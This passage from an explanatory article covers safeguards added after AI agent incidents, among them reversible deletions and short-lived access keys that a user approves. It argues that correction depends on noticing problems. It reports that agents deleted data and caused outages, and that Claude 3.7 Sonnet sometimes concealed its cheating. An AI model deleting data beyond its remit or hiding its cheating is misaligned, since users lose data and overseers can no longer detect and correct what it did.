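Railway also kept allowing agents to use its service. According to daily.dev, anyone who deletes data through Railway's system now has 48 hours to undo it. The company has added a new way for agents to connect, with access keys that expire quickly and permissions that a user has to approve. These changes limit agents' access and make their mistakes easier to reverse, but also make agents more convenient to use. If such protections work, firms may give agents more work than they did before the incident.

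This kind of correction requires someone to notice the problem. Yue saw her emails disappearing within minutes, and the PocketOS outage was obvious to the company's customers. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach about three months late, and until then had no reason to change anything. An agent that concealed what it had done, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes concealed its cheating, could keep its access for much longer.
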